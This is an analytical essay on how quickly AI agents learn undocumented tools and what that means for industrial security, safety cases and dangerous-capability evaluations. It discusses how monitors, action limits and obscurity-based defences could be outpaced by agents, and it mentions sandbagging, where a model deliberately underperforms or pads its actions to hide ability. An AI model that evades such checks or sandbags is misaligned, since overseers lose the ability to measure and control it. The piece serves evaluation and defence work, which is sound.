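Johnson (2016), in *The control system kill chain*, recalls an older belief that industrial control systems were "somewhat impervious to outsider threats" because they were custom-built and proprietary. Cary and Cebul (2020), in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*, make the more careful claim that two factories producing the same goods can have very different control systems, because their layouts, regulations and equipment suppliers differ. An attack on one therefore won't necessarily work on the other. Niskin (2025), in *Webs of Deception*, adds that maintenance staff often live near the plant, while a remote attacker has to map it from a computer screen on the other side of the world.

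Human attackers have had to do a lot of work to cause a particular physical effect, because they need what the industry calls process comprehension, a nearly complete understanding of how the plant works. But experience with one plant's equipment can partly carry over to another, because ten companies held 67% of the global factory automation market in 2019, according to Cary and Cebul.

Security engineers call reliance on an attacker's ignorance "security through obscurity", usually as a criticism. The classic objection is Kerckhoffs's principle, published by the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883, that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design applies the same idea to computer systems, whose protection "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" (quoted in Shostack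 + Friends Blog, 2005). An open design lets many people look for flaws, and nobody can keep the design of a widely sold product secret for long.

Princeton CITP's *Security by Obscurity* gives two reasons why keys make better secrets than designs. Owners can easily use different keys in different places, so losing one does limited damage, whereas designs are hard to vary. It is also possible to calculate how much work it takes to guess a random key, but not to predict how hard a design will be to guess.

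The results with AI agents support the second reason. How well a hidden design protects a system depends on who is trying to learn it, whereas a 128-bit key has the same number of possible values whoever is guessing. The scrambled names in *ScrambleToolBench* stopped GPT-5.4 in most episodes but never stopped Claude Sonnet 5, so an owner who had tested the barrier only with GPT-5.4 would have greatly overestimated it.

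Fast learning also weakens the barrier Cary and Cebul describe, because differences between sites protect them only if each new site takes a lot of work to learn. Some agents need about 50 actions to learn enough of an unfamiliar command set to finish a first task, and they can save what they learn as notes for other agents.

*Security Through Obscurity*, from CERIAS, a research centre at Purdue University, defends obscurity as one layer of security among several, although its author had helped popularise the slogan against it. A hidden design makes an attacker do more work and forces them to probe the system, which can warn the owner. But CERIAS advises owners not to rely mainly on secrecy, because a secret design offers little protection once someone discovers it.

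Secrecy does little to protect a system that an attacker can easily probe, and more when probing is difficult or impossible, according to an argument by the legal scholar Peter Swire that Princeton CITP summarises. Probing was easy in *ScrambleToolBench*, where commands were harmless and error messages helpful, and much harder on the microscope, where a test could change the tip. The evidence therefore weakens the assumption most for software that gives quick and accurate feedback. It applies less to slow equipment with unreliable sensors.

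### Changing the interface regularly

An owner could try to keep the system unfamiliar by changing it. Swire (2001), in *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security*, compares a hidden defence to a pit covered with leaves, which may catch the first intruder but which later ones learn to walk around. If the owner keeps filling in old pits and digging new ones at unpredictable times, old maps become useless and each attack is like the first.

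Changing an interface so that every attack is a first attack helps against agents only if first attacks are difficult, and the strongest agents are already fairly good at operating unfamiliar interfaces. When seven of the 28 commands in *ScrambleToolBench* switched names, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 needed about 20 extra actions per task. Renaming all 28 would probably require about as much work from them as their first task did, or somewhat more if their old notes misled them. The owner would have to change the interface again each time, and each change would add only that much work, whereas a new random key restores the full difficulty of guessing.

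A limit on the number of actions could make a change more effective. If an agent needs 20 actions to recover from a change, a system that stops it after ten and calls an operator would probably catch it, but one that allows thousands would not. The completion rates fit this, since time windows of ten actions lowered Claude Sonnet 5's rate and changing names alone did not. Toh and colleagues expect a harder kind of drift to lower scores under a fixed limit, but they expect that agents with enough actions could still recover by trying everything.

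The experiment offers only weak support for changing interfaces as a defence. It was designed to test whether agents can adapt to software updates, and it covered one pattern of change with 20 episodes per model. The agents' main weakness was that they didn't use their own notes to trace where a command had gone. Developers could train models to do this or build a harness that does the lookup for them, so a defence that depends on this weakness might stop working with the next model.

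Regular changes also make the system harder for its intended users to operate. People took far longer to finish Dubey and colleagues' platform game without its familiar cues. An operator who has to stop a pump in an emergency shouldn't have to search for a button that moved last night. The owner could give authorised users an up-to-date list of the new names, but security would then depend on keeping that list secret. It would be simpler to leave the interface alone and require a proper key.

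### Time and errors as a warning

Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, argue that attackers who want to cause serious physical effects have to learn the industrial process in detail, and that the extra stages this requires give defenders more chances to detect them. OT Security Notes' *Cyber Kill Chain* (2026), a set of lecture notes on industrial security, still teaches this.

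Past attacks support the argument. Cary and Cebul report that some attackers spent up to seven months inside a target's network before acting. In 2014, a spying program reportedly revealed its presence by accidentally triggering an emergency shutdown at a plant. In 2017, an error in another program caused a shutdown at a Saudi oil and gas plant before the attackers could do physical damage. Cary and Cebul recommend that the US government train a team to search industrial networks for intruders, partly because intruders need so much time there.

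Agents can be much faster than people on a simple machine. Ilie and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 needed less than ten minutes for four robot-dog tasks that took people hours. This doesn't show that an agent could learn to operate a power station in a day, because the seven months may have included more than learning, and a researcher had plugged the laptop into the robot dog. Still, a defence that works against someone who spends months learning a system may not work if an agent can learn it in an afternoon.

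Even an ideal agent learning the commands in *ScrambleToolBench* would make deliberate mistakes in 19 of its 47 calls. An error rate of about 40% would be conspicuous to anyone watching, but at one call every ten seconds, the whole sequence would last less than eight minutes. An automatic alarm could catch it in time, while a person who reads the log at the end of a shift would find it too late.

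The number of errors matters as well as their speed. Suppose a monitor notices each error with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it notices at least one of *n* errors is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each error, an agent that makes 100 errors has a 99% chance of being noticed. With 19 errors the chance is 62%, and with ten it is 40%. The 5% is invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, which real ones rarely are. To get back to 99% with 19 errors, the monitor would need about a 22% chance of noticing each one. An agent that learns from fewer actions is therefore harder to notice, even if it takes just as long.

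The time an agent spends reasoning may leave no trace on the machine. During RAX's first successful run with the air fryer, the robot mostly stood still. Errors may also become a less useful warning as more companies use agents for ordinary work, since authorised agents make errors too when learning a new program.

The assumption is much stronger for slow or delicate equipment, where fast reasoning can't shorten the wait after each change and collisions are easy to notice. Owners can also keep their monitoring secret, and obscurity lasts longer in a detection system than in a barrier. Swire points out that anyone who sees somebody fall into a pit learns that it is there, while a hidden camera can record many intruders without being discovered.

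In 2020, Cary and Cebul predicted that machine learning would reduce the number of failed attacks by the most advanced groups but would not help less skilled ones. The second prediction now looks doubtful as a general rule about AI, because Claude clearly helped the non-experts in the first phase of Project Fetch. This is only indirect evidence, since a robot dog is far simpler than an industrial plant.

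### Physical equipment

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) answers the objection that AI has no body by arguing that AI can also affect the world through software, organisations and human operators. The physical actions an AI system can take depend on what its interfaces permit.

A better argument for the assumption is that controlling important equipment is hard, though not impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer describes his team's project on whether AI could cause human extinction. The team concluded that an AI system would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to hide its actions and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep going without people. The difficulty of controlling physical systems is therefore one reason for the team's relative optimism,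 though Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI system with all four.

The same researcher is less reassuring about robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from carrying out an attacker's instructions. They are describing a possible future in which AI matches people at every intellectual task and mobile, dexterous robots are common. They also expect the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and think companies could reduce the risks by properly applying existing good practice.

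The assumption is that an AI system has no connection to the equipment and that it couldn't operate the equipment even if it were connected. The hardware trials weaken the second belief. After the first phase of Project Fetch, Anthropic predicted that models would soon be able to work with hardware they had never encountered. Opus 4.7's later progress with the robot dog only partly supports this prediction, because the robot wasn't a new kind of hardware.

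Learning speed has no direct effect on whether a connection exists. As Cary and Cebul note, a mechanical pressure-release valve that isn't on any network still limits the damage, however well an attacker understands the plant. But owners often create connections deliberately, as when an energy company lets an agent adjust its turbines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that the risk of losing control of an AI system depends heavily on where people use it, including how critical the connected systems are and what the AI has permission to do.

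Owners are therefore safer restricting what the equipment can do than counting on an agent not knowing how to operate it. A floor-cleaning robot without arms can't open a valve, even if an agent learns all its commands in a minute. Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised robots over general ones, minimum security standards, and bans on especially risky combinations of abilities.

### Last year's failed test

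Developers use tests that an AI system has failed as evidence in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. An inability argument claims that a system can't cause serious harm even if nobody tries to prevent it. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) uses this kind of argument because it is the simplest and best understood. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) noted that developers were relying mainly on inability arguments to claim that their systems couldn't cause catastrophic harm.

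*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches one such argument. It divides the claim into several red lines, which are abilities the system must not have, and gives evidence that the system hasn't crossed any of them. The paper offers this sketch only as an illustration and doesn't claim that such a safety case would be sufficient.

*Safety Cases* (2024) explains how a model's failure on tests can support a claim that it is safe. A red team lists strategies that users or the AI itself could follow to cause harm, then designs proxy tasks, which are safer tests that any system able to carry out those strategies should pass. If the model fails the proxy tasks even after extra training on them, the team infers that it can't carry out the strategies either.

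This inference assumes that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the users and the AI are, and that the extra training brings out what the model can do. It also assumes that models remain incapable "even as they learn or are modified during the deployment window", the period in which people use them. None of these works claims that a failure by last year's model is strong evidence about this year's model. People make that mistake when they rely on an old result without checking that its assumptions still hold.

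The results on undocumented tools show how an inability can end without a new model. GPT-6 Astra's score on *ARC-AGI-3* depended heavily on its harness, so a user with better software may succeed where the tester failed. An agent can also learn while people are using it. For example, a model that has never seen a certain pump may fail every question about it, yet be able to learn its commands in an afternoon. A safety case therefore needs evidence about what the model can learn, which a test of its existing knowledge doesn't provide.

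*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* raises a related problem with arguments that a system lacks the necessary tools or access. A highly autonomous system might obtain them without its developer intending it to, so a list of its current tools and access is weak evidence of what it will have later.

Some inabilities do last. Ten months of progress weren't enough for Claude to make the robot dog fetch the ball. A failed test is also much better evidence when the model failed by a wide margin and the testers gave it good supporting software. Suppose a task requires *M* times the ability that a test measured, and ability doubles every *d* months. The inability then lasts about

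*d* × log₂ *M* months

If *M* is 8, three doublings close the gap. That takes 36 months if ability doubles once a year, but only 12 if it doubles every four months. If a better harness doubles what the model can do, *M* falls to 4, and at the faster rate the gap closes in eight months instead of 12.

Real abilities don't grow as smoothly as the formula assumes, so it can't reliably predict when a test result will go out of date. The *ARC-AGI-3* scores of March 2026 were all below 1%, and anyone who relied on them for a year would have been wrong within six months, though scores don't usually rise that fast.

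Once a model is able to cause serious harm, its developer needs a different safety argument. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes a control argument, in which the developer accepts that a system could cause serious harm but claims that restrictions prevent it from doing so. A control argument can still depend on something the agent is unable to do. If a developer considers an agent safe because it has no manual for the machine it is connected to, the argument holds only until the agent learns to operate the machine.

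*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) gives advancing capabilities as one reason adequate safety constraints can become inadequate. It also warns that people who depend on a system may be unwilling to restrict it or take it offline, even when they recognise the need. A company whose factory can no longer run without an agent may therefore be slow to accept that the agent's safety case is no longer valid.

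## How dangerous-capability evaluations should measure it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into a hospital's computers. Developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If one of those safeguards depends on an agent not knowing how to work a machine, the evaluation should measure how fast the agent can learn to work it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published thresholds don't directly require this measurement.

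### What the safety frameworks cover

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if a model has them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have enough access and autonomy to carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. The fourth concerns AI that could automate or greatly accelerate the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics and AI itself.

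The policy mentions robotics only as a field of research. A model could cross the threshold by designing better robots without operating one. For now, Anthropic evaluates only AI research under this threshold, which it considers easier to assess.

The sabotage threshold is more relevant to tool learning. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems won't carry out such sabotage, and expects early versions of this argument to rely heavily on what the systems can't do. Fast tool learning weakens arguments based on what a system can't do.

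In its November 2025 post on the first phase of *Project Fetch*, Anthropic also described Claude's advantage at connecting to hardware as something to keep tracking, and called the task "surprisingly difficult now for anyone". It said automated AI research could bring advances too fast for evaluators to keep up with. If its models approached the threshold for such research, Anthropic wrote, it would need to monitor their "facility for robotics and other hardware", because this might improve abruptly. Anthropic didn't specify in the post what level of skill would require it to act.

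In one of Anthropic's older evaluations, Claude has to train a machine-learning model that could control a simulated four-legged robot. The task is part of testing whether Claude can do AI research. A good score mainly shows skill at machine learning, and is little evidence of how quickly Claude could work out an unfamiliar robot's commands.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability qualifies for tracking only if it offers a plausible and measurable route to severe harm that wasn't possible with the tools of about 2021, and if that harm would be immediate or impossible to stop once it begins. Tool learning probably wouldn't qualify by itself, because it does harm only when combined with something else, such as access to a dangerous machine.

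The higher of the two biological thresholds refers most clearly to physical equipment. It includes a model that, once connected to tools and equipment, could make a biological threat from start to finish without human help. This covers the control of equipment for that one purpose, whether or not the equipment comes with a manual.

Tool learning would fit better among OpenAI's research categories, which include abilities that may not be dangerous in themselves but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. One existing category is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework, which gives the company an opportunity to add tool learning.

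Cybersecurity tests may include some tool learning, but they don't separate it from other skills. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on what it can do "with the right tools and access". That rating doesn't show how long Astra would need to master an undocumented tool. A failure can be just as hard to interpret, as when models got stuck in AISI's industrial range before reaching the control system.

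Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses capability levels. The April version added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the addition but criticised the framework for relying on the company's own judgement. In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assessed the model's abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

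In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices align with the code of practice for general-purpose AI under the European Union's AI Act, and with a Californian law. The document covers cyberattacks, the same four kinds of weapon, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Developers could report tool learning under an existing area like these. For example, how fast an agent learns to operate an unfamiliar valve controller is relevant to loss of control.

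### Counting actions as well as successes

*ScrambleToolBench*, the test with 28 randomly named commands, shows why a success rate isn't enough. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every episode, but Toh and colleagues also counted their actions:

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes completed, scrambled names | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Actions per episode, scrambled names | 115.8 | 80.8 |
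| Actions per episode, ordinary names | 25.6 | 25.1 |
| Extra actions with scrambled names | 90.2 | 55.7 |

Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are almost equally efficient when the commands have their ordinary names, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from working out what the commands do. The number of extra actions needed for this was 62% higher for Claude Sonnet 5 than for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

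If the owner of a similar system installed an alarm that stopped any user after 100 actions, the averages suggest that Gemini 3.1 Pro would usually finish before the alarm and Claude Sonnet 5 usually wouldn't. The owner couldn't tell from success rates alone whether 100 was a sensible limit, because both models succeeded every time.

Averaging action counts over completed episodes is fair here because both models completed all 20, but it can make a model that often fails look better than it is, since it leaves out its failures. Action counts also weigh every action equally, while on a real machine one action that can't be undone may matter more than 50 harmless ones.

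An evaluation therefore needs several measures:

| Measure | What it is useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | Whether the agent can learn the tool at all | Can't separate fast and slow learners that all succeed |
| Actions at first contact | How many chances there are to notice or stop the agent | Combines learning the tool with doing the task |
| Extra actions without a manual | How much the missing manual slows the agent | Requires a documented version of the same task |
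| Failed calls | How conspicuous the agent is while learning | Deliberate tests count the same as careless mistakes |
| Irreversible actions | How much damage learning could do | A simulator has to model the damage realistically |
| Clock time | Whether a person could step in | Depends on computing speed and the machine's own delays |

The number of extra actions an agent needs without a manual is the most direct measure of tool learning. It is easy to obtain in a simulator, where the evaluator only has to run the same tasks with and without the manual. For a safeguard, the total number of actions may matter more, because an action can set off an alarm whether the agent is learning the tool or already using it to do the task.

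### Making sure the tool is new

A test can't measure learning if the model already knows the answer. Toh and colleagues give the commands new random names in every episode and generate the tasks from 20 templates, filling in different file paths, usernames and other details each time. This prevents a model from memorising the solutions, but the functions and types of task stay the same. The code is public, so a developer could generate thousands of practice episodes. A model trained on them would still have to learn which name belongs to which function, but it would know from the start which 28 functions to look for.

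ARC Prize believes something similar happened with its first two tests, *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2*, in which a model sees a few examples of a pattern in coloured grids and has to apply it. The test puzzles were private, so models couldn't memorise the answers. But *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can get around this when the private puzzles resemble public ones. The developer asks a model to invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, a private one is likely to resemble something the model has practised.

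Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly identified 3 as green and 6 as magenta when it had received only numbers. Nothing about the numbers indicates these colours. Even a model that knew the ten colours in the puzzles would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly.

The model's training data therefore almost certainly included material from the tests. This doesn't show that Google included it deliberately, and ARC Prize leaves that question open. The first set of puzzles dates from 2019, so a model could easily have learned the colour code from public discussions. It's also unclear how much the exposure raised the model's score, since knowing that 3 means green isn't enough to solve a puzzle.

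Evaluators can look for similar signs in other tests. If an agent refers to a pump's emergency stop before anything has revealed that the pump has one, it may have seen the test before, or it may just be guessing from other pumps. An arbitrary detail, like the colour code, is much better evidence of earlier exposure than a plausible one. But the absence of such references is only weak evidence that the test is new to the agent, because an agent can rely on what it has seen without mentioning it.

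*ARC-AGI-3* has more than four private games for every public one, whereas *ARC-AGI-2* had about ten public puzzles for every private one. The Foundation also made the private games differ from the public ones. The competition has its own private set because testing a commercial model means sending the games to its developer's servers, where they could leak.

The Foundation never puts public-set scores on its official leaderboard. To show how little they can mean, it released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

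Outsiders can't check whether a private test's tasks are fair or its scoring is right. This is a bigger problem when developers run dangerous-capability evaluations on their own models, because the company that trains the model also holds the test. Outside evaluators could bring tasks that the developer has never seen. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside groups began evaluating the company's alignment, safeguards and monitoring in November. Tests of tool learning could use a similar arrangement.

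### Choosing the human baseline

*ARC-AGI-3* compares models with members of the public, which makes sense for games that nobody has played. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the right comparison depends on the safeguard. If a plant's owner assumes that intruders need months to understand its controls, the evaluator should compare the agent with skilled intruders. If the owner relies on an operator to step in, the operator's reaction time matters more than how fast a person could learn the system.

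Safety frameworks already specify baselines for other abilities. One of OpenAI's biological thresholds is based on how much a model helps people with basic technical training, compared with the tools available in 2021. For one of its weapons thresholds, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Fixing a year matters because people now use AI themselves. If the baseline were people with the latest models, it would rise as those models improved, and the test could miss a large increase in risk.

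Human testers also help find faults in a test. While developing its games, ARC Prize held testing sessions three times a week and looked for levels where many players stopped. It then watched recordings of those levels, because a common stopping point often meant the rules were unclear or the difficulty had jumped by accident. Without such checks, an evaluator could blame a model's lack of ability for a failure caused by bad task design.

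Besides providing the baseline, people can be tested with and without a model, which can give an earlier warning than testing the model alone. In 2025, Claude couldn't connect to the robot dog by itself, but the team that used it finished the shared tasks in about half the time the other team took. A test of Claude alone would have recorded only the failure. Anthropic argued at the time that models can often soon do alone what they now help people do. Ten months later, a newer model did most of the robot-dog tasks by itself.

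### Strong harnesses and repeated runs

Elicitation is an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's best performance. OpenAI's policy is to test at the highest settings, with the best harness available and a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal would look like an inability. If the company plans to release a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the testers should also consider training it further, because outsiders will be able to. OpenAI treats any single round of test results as a lower bound on what the model can do, since harnesses keep improving.

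ARC Prize's minimal harness would be a poor choice for dangerous-capability evaluations, because GPT-6 Astra scored far lower in it than in a harness that preserved the model's reasoning. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated comparison, lists seven company policies that cover elicitation, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

An evaluator who wants to know the fewest actions an agent might need should try several harnesses, because the one with the highest success rate may not be the most efficient. With scrambled but stable names, persistent memory raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's completion rate from 60% to 85%, and its average number of actions in completed episodes fell from 106.6 to 92.9. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed every episode with or without the memory, but used slightly more actions with it (84.8 against 80.8).

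A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under OpenAI's framework, evaluators can either find an elicitation method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon also has a section on sandbagging. Sandbagging could be especially hard to detect in a test that counts actions, because a model could complete every task but take unnecessary actions. The fewest actions in any run would therefore be a more cautious estimate than the average.

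Repeated runs matter even if the model does its best. Toh and colleagues limited their tests to 20 episodes per model in each condition because of the cost. A model that succeeds one time in ten would still fail all 20 about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), yet someone who could try ten times with it would have a 65% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A model that completes all 20 episodes could plausibly have a true success rate as low as 86%.

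If a user can practise on a copy of a program, the agent's best run matters more than its average, because the user can discard the failures. If one serious mistake would break the machine, the average matters more, because the agent may not get a second attempt. Evaluators should report both figures and the number of runs, since the best of 100 runs will usually look better than the best of five.

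### Testing again

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. OpenAI's framework applies to every new frontier model the company plans to release, and to changes such as important new features or letting users train a model further.

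Those rules cover many of the ways tool learning could improve, but an outsider can build a better harness without any new release. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations as needed. Anthropic's two triggers for a separate analysis both concern new models, so a better harness might not be assessed until the next regular report.

Testing every release is practical only if the test is inexpensive to run. OpenAI uses automated tests for routine checks and slower studies, such as expert or laboratory trials, when it needs stronger evidence. Tool learning suits this approach because *ScrambleToolBench* runs in a lightweight Python simulator, and a developer could use something similar for every release. Trials with real robots or instruments could follow when the automated score reaches a threshold chosen in advance. For a system that stops users after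 100 actions, the threshold might be an average of 200 actions, which would leave some margin for better harnesses and lucky runs.

Tests can become outdated quickly. *ARC-AGI-1* came out in 2019 and remained a useful measure until 2024, according to ARC Prize. But the best score on *ARC-AGI-3* rose from below 1% to 100% in nine months.

Counting actions keeps a test useful for longer, though not indefinitely. On *ScrambleToolBench* with stable names, an agent that first identified all 28 commands would need 48 actions for the first task and five for each of the other four, or 68 in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro's average of 80.8 is close to that. An agent can use fewer than 68 actions by skipping commands it doesn't need, but not far fewer unless it is lucky. The version in which commands change leaves more room for improvement, since Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 1.8 times as many actions as an ideal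 agent would need.

Evaluators need the next test ready before models master the current one. If they wait until every model scores 100%, they won't be able to measure further improvement while they build a replacement.

### Whether a public benchmark speeds up the ability

A benchmark gives developers a target, so publishing one could help create the ability it was meant to warn about. Some evidence for this comes from ARC Prize, which predicted that its new test would lead to significant progress in harnesses during 2026. Schema and other harnesses did appear that year. Its 2024 competition, which offered more than $1 million in prizes, attracted 1,430 teams and helped establish test-time training, in which a model continues to learn from the examples in the test itself.

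Such methods can outlast the benchmark, because ARC Prize expects the best general ideas from outside harnesses to end up in developers' own products and eventually in the models. A public ranking could also start a race by showing a company or government that it has fallen behind in an ability it hadn't thought about.

The main reply is that people can't defend against an ability they don't know about. If a pump has no password, its owner has little reason to add one while everyone believes that agents can't learn the pump's commands. Developers also have commercial reasons to build agents that can cope with badly documented software, whether or not anyone measures that ability. Claude's progress with the robot dog supports this reply, because Anthropic had made no special effort to teach its models robotics.

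That example shows that the ability can grow without a benchmark, though benchmarks may still have an effect. How much a benchmark adds probably depends on what its developers publish. Other companies can learn from a score what is possible, practise in a public test environment, and copy the method in a published harness. Evaluators can release the scores and a general description and keep the rest private, although this makes their results harder to check.

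Whether to make a test public also depends on its content. Abstract games and scrambled file commands teach general skills that companies already want their agents to have, so the benefit of measuring those skills openly probably outweighs the small amount the tests add to their development. A public, realistic simulation of a power station's controls would let anyone train an agent on the system its owners want to protect, so the case for keeping that kind of test private is much stronger.
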